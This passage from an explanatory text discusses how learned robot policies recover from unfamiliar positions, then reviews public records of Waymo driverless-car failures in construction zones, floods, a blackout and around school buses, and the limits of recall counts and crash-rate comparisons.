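They tested this on a real robot arm that had learned by behaviour cloning:

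| Task | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and drop it into a bin | 25% | 55% |
| The same, after training on actions recorded one step out of time | 0% | 50% |
| The same, after someone pushed the arm away at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Push an object to a target | 20% | 25% |

The largest gain came when the arm had been pushed out of place but the scene was otherwise ordinary. With recovery, the arm grasped the object every time, though it did not always finish the task. Performance on the pushing task improved little, so returning to familiar positions does not correct every error.

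The pull also weakens far from the data. If ρ is a single bell curve, its slope five standard deviations from the centre is about 33,000 times smaller than at one standard deviation. A fixed η would then barely move the robot where it most needs correcting. A larger η would help there, but could make the robot overshoot when it is closer to the data.

Reichlin and colleagues' controller has no separate check for obstacles, so its path back to a familiar position could lead through something that was absent from the demonstrations. The familiar position may also have become unsafe. For example, a car that has swerved around debris should not return to the centre of its lane until it has passed the debris. Steering back works best when the unfamiliarity comes from the robot's own position. A car behind a truck full of traffic lights may already be in the middle of its lane at an ordinary speed,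 so it has no more familiar position to return to.

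## Deployment records: driverless cars in unusual road conditions

Driverless cars on public roads have to cope with whatever weather, power cuts and roadworks they meet, whereas in an experiment researchers choose what changes and by how much. The cars' records are therefore evidence of which unusual situations come up in practice and how well fallbacks work in live traffic.

### What companies have to report

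Driverless cars probably have the fullest public record of any machines run by learned policies. Passers-by film them, and in the United States their operators must report many crashes and all safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Warehouse robots' mistakes, by contrast, seldom become public. Waymo's record is especially long, because its cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into how they behave around school buses.

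Operators report crashes under a rule called the Standing General Order. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo car had stopped when another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck the Waymo. Waymo had to report this because the cyclist went to hospital, so a crash report does not by itself show that the driverless car made a mistake. The public version omits the exact date and the street names.

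One crash that led to an investigation happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day and said the child had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026).

A recall of a driverless car often means a software update or a limit on where it drives. The company's filing gives the number of vehicles, the defect, a timeline and the remedy. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, though two of the three include a partial explanation under another heading.

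Driverless cars combine learned parts, such as networks that recognise objects, with rules that engineers wrote. Treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop seems to be a written rule, while predicting what a bus will do next probably relies on a learned model. The filings describe the behaviour of the whole car, so readers often cannot tell whether a learned policy was at fault.

### Construction zones on freeways

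Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some of its cars drove into closed parts of freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists six cases in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks.

The Bay Area cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car with the wrong priorities might, for example, drive through a gap between cones to get around a slow truck. Better recognition of cones would not fix that, because the fault would be in how the car responds.

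Waymo's software update addressed both problems. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger if they recognize the zone late.

It is unclear whether these closures lacked close precedents. Waymo's researchers included construction zones as a category when they searched the company's driving logs for rare events, so Waymo had plenty of examples of some kinds. But Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Examples of closed city streets may be of little use for handling a closed lane where traffic moves at 65 mph.

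### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads, which can lead to a loss of control.

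This is a clear failure of response, since the car had the information it needed. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many hazards, such as a patch of gravel, but in deep water it may be no better than carrying on. Similarly, in the earlier example, averaging steering left and steering right led straight into the obstacle. Waymo has not explained why its car continued, so this comparison does not identify the cause.

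*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that describes a passenger escaping through a window after a Waymo car drove into floodwater.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With about 1,000 cars in the city, that is roughly seven each. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

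Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote helpers send the cars advice but do not drive them, and that a car normally proceeds once it receives the advice. During the blackout, many cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

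The backlog may not be the whole explanation, since Waymo says only that it caused delays "in some cases". Several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their helpers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse. Smith labelled these ideas speculation and later added Waymo's account to the article.

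Smith also objects to calling a stop in a traffic lane a safe fallback. Engineers call the state a car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition". For four years, Smith has argued that the definition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a car that stops in the middle of a junction could count as safe.

### Why a fallback for one car can fail for a fleet

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark signals, and Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. Each car's situation therefore had good precedents, but there was no precedent for the fleet's situation, in which hundreds of cars might need the same few helpers at once.

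Suppose that each of n cars needs help with probability p at any moment, and let X be the number that need it. The average of X is np. Its variance also depends on ρ, the correlation between any two cars:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, an average of 10 need it at once. If they need help independently of one another (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 3, and a team of 20 helpers is large enough more than 99.8% of the time. If the correlation between cars, ρ, is 0.1, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 32. The helpers then have little to do on most days, but occasionally a hundred or more cars need them at once. A company that sized its team from the average would not discover that the team was too small until such a day.

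Cars waiting for help can also block others. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking each other, and points out that helpers may need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a confusing set of cones, whereas human drivers make different choices and some of them get it right. Of the 13 construction-zone events in Waymo's filing, five happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. A single badly marked closure could account for several of them, so the 13 events may be much weaker evidence of how often the cars fail than 13 independent events would be.

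### A familiar situation after a software update

Waymo's cars had encountered school buses long before they began passing them illegally. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting behind or beside a stopped bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

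A detector that looks for unfamiliar camera images would probably not have helped, because a stopped school bus is an ordinary sight. The update changed the output of the car's prediction software, which is an input to the feature that keeps the car out of the way. Engineers can therefore create an unfamiliar situation for one part of a system by improving another, even if nothing on the road changes.

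Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that waiting for a school bus took priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way.

### Limits on where and when cars drive

On the same day as the flood, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather information and changes to the cars' maps. It did this without waiting for a policy that could handle deep water. The restriction narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which they may operate.

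In the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, keeping cars off certain roads reduces ν, the share of situations that are novel, while better software reduces f_new, the failure rate in those situations. Restricting roads is quick and does not depend on how well the policy generalises. It also protects every car at once, which matters when a storm or blackout affects the whole fleet.

An operating restriction still depends on someone predicting the problem. Waymo can map planned roadworks, and its construction-zone remedy included better information about them, but it cannot map an emergency closure or a flash flood in advance. Each restriction also reduces the service, and a car that avoids flooded roads collects fewer examples of them to learn from.

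A restriction can also stay in place for a long time. Waymo described the flood limits as an interim remedy when it filed the recall in May 2026. NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report because the filing did not describe a final remedy.

For blackouts, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests for help, but it also means that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions. If some of those checks had caught mistakes, the cars would now make those mistakes. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

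### Problems that came back

Incidents continued after both the school-bus update and the construction-zone update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

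A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after the software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

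The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 12 in the next four, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 3. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

The freeway problem has a longer history:

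| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
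| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo still had no permanent fix at the end of November.

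That makes 11 incidents in 40 days in autumn, compared with the 13 that Waymo listed over 38 days in spring. The similar totals are not enough to conclude that the June software update failed, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its fleet had grown by autumn, and nobody has published how many freeway miles the cars drove in either period. The two recalls may also define an incident differently. But the problem continued in closures that the update was supposed to help the cars recognise.

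Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for junctions where a person directs traffic, having finished updating its cars on 6 November. The recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If so, the car needed to remember an instruction after losing sight of the officer, and more training images of police officers would not necessarily fix that.

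Some incidents are hard to classify. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car stranded at a rail crossing when the gates came down on 17 November. The car reversed through a gate and cleared the tracks. Breaking the gate may have been the best action available by then, even if an earlier mistake had put the car on the tracks.

### Crash rates against human drivers

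Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, as Rivers notes. Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rate without the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare deaths.

The figure comes from Waymo and depends on which human drivers the company compares its cars with. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, according to Claims Journal. A fair benchmark has to match the cities, types of road and weather in which the cars operate. People keep driving on freeways and in heavy rain when Waymo has withdrawn its cars. If the human figure includes those conditions, part of the difference comes from where and when the cars drive rather than how well they drive.

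Even a well-matched crash rate is an average, and ordinary driving dominates it. Suppose human drivers have 1 serious crash per million miles in all conditions, and 0.1% of miles involve something highly unusual. A driverless car has 0.04 crashes per million ordinary miles but 10 per million unusual ones. Its overall rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.04 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.05$$

which is 95% lower than the human rate. The car is ten times as dangerous as a person in unusual conditions, but it is so much safer the rest of the time that it still prevents most serious crashes. These numbers are invented, and the car could equally well be safer than people in both conditions. The 95% figure cannot settle which is true.

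Many of the failures in unusual conditions would not affect a crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn closed-lane incidents. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance during a blackout might do serious harm without hitting anything.

### Near misses and successes that nobody counts

A crash usually leads to a report, but a near miss may be recorded only in the company's own logs. The first school-bus case led to no citation, and the public record of it comes from Waymo's recall filing. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but according to Maxwell, the bill did not advance. Someone happened to film many of the incidents that became public, so the public record probably covers busy streets in San Francisco better than empty roads at night.

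Records of successes are even harder to find. Waymo told CNN that incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but most rides involve no flood, closure or blackout. Suppose a company had 1,000 incidents in 10 million rides, or 0.01%. If only 5,000 of those rides involved a highly unusual situation, and every incident happened on one of them, the cars would have failed in 20% of such situations.

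Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals crossed is a rare case of a company publishing its successes. But the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of times a car got stuck. If cars got stuck 70 times, the rate would be about 1%, and if they got stuck 700 times, it would be about 9%. The crossings also all took place on a single day, most of them probably at similar junctions, so the cars did not handle 7,000 different situations.

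The number of recalls is a poor way to compare companies because a large fleet encounters more floods and road closures than a small one, and a company that monitors its cars closely will find more faults to report.
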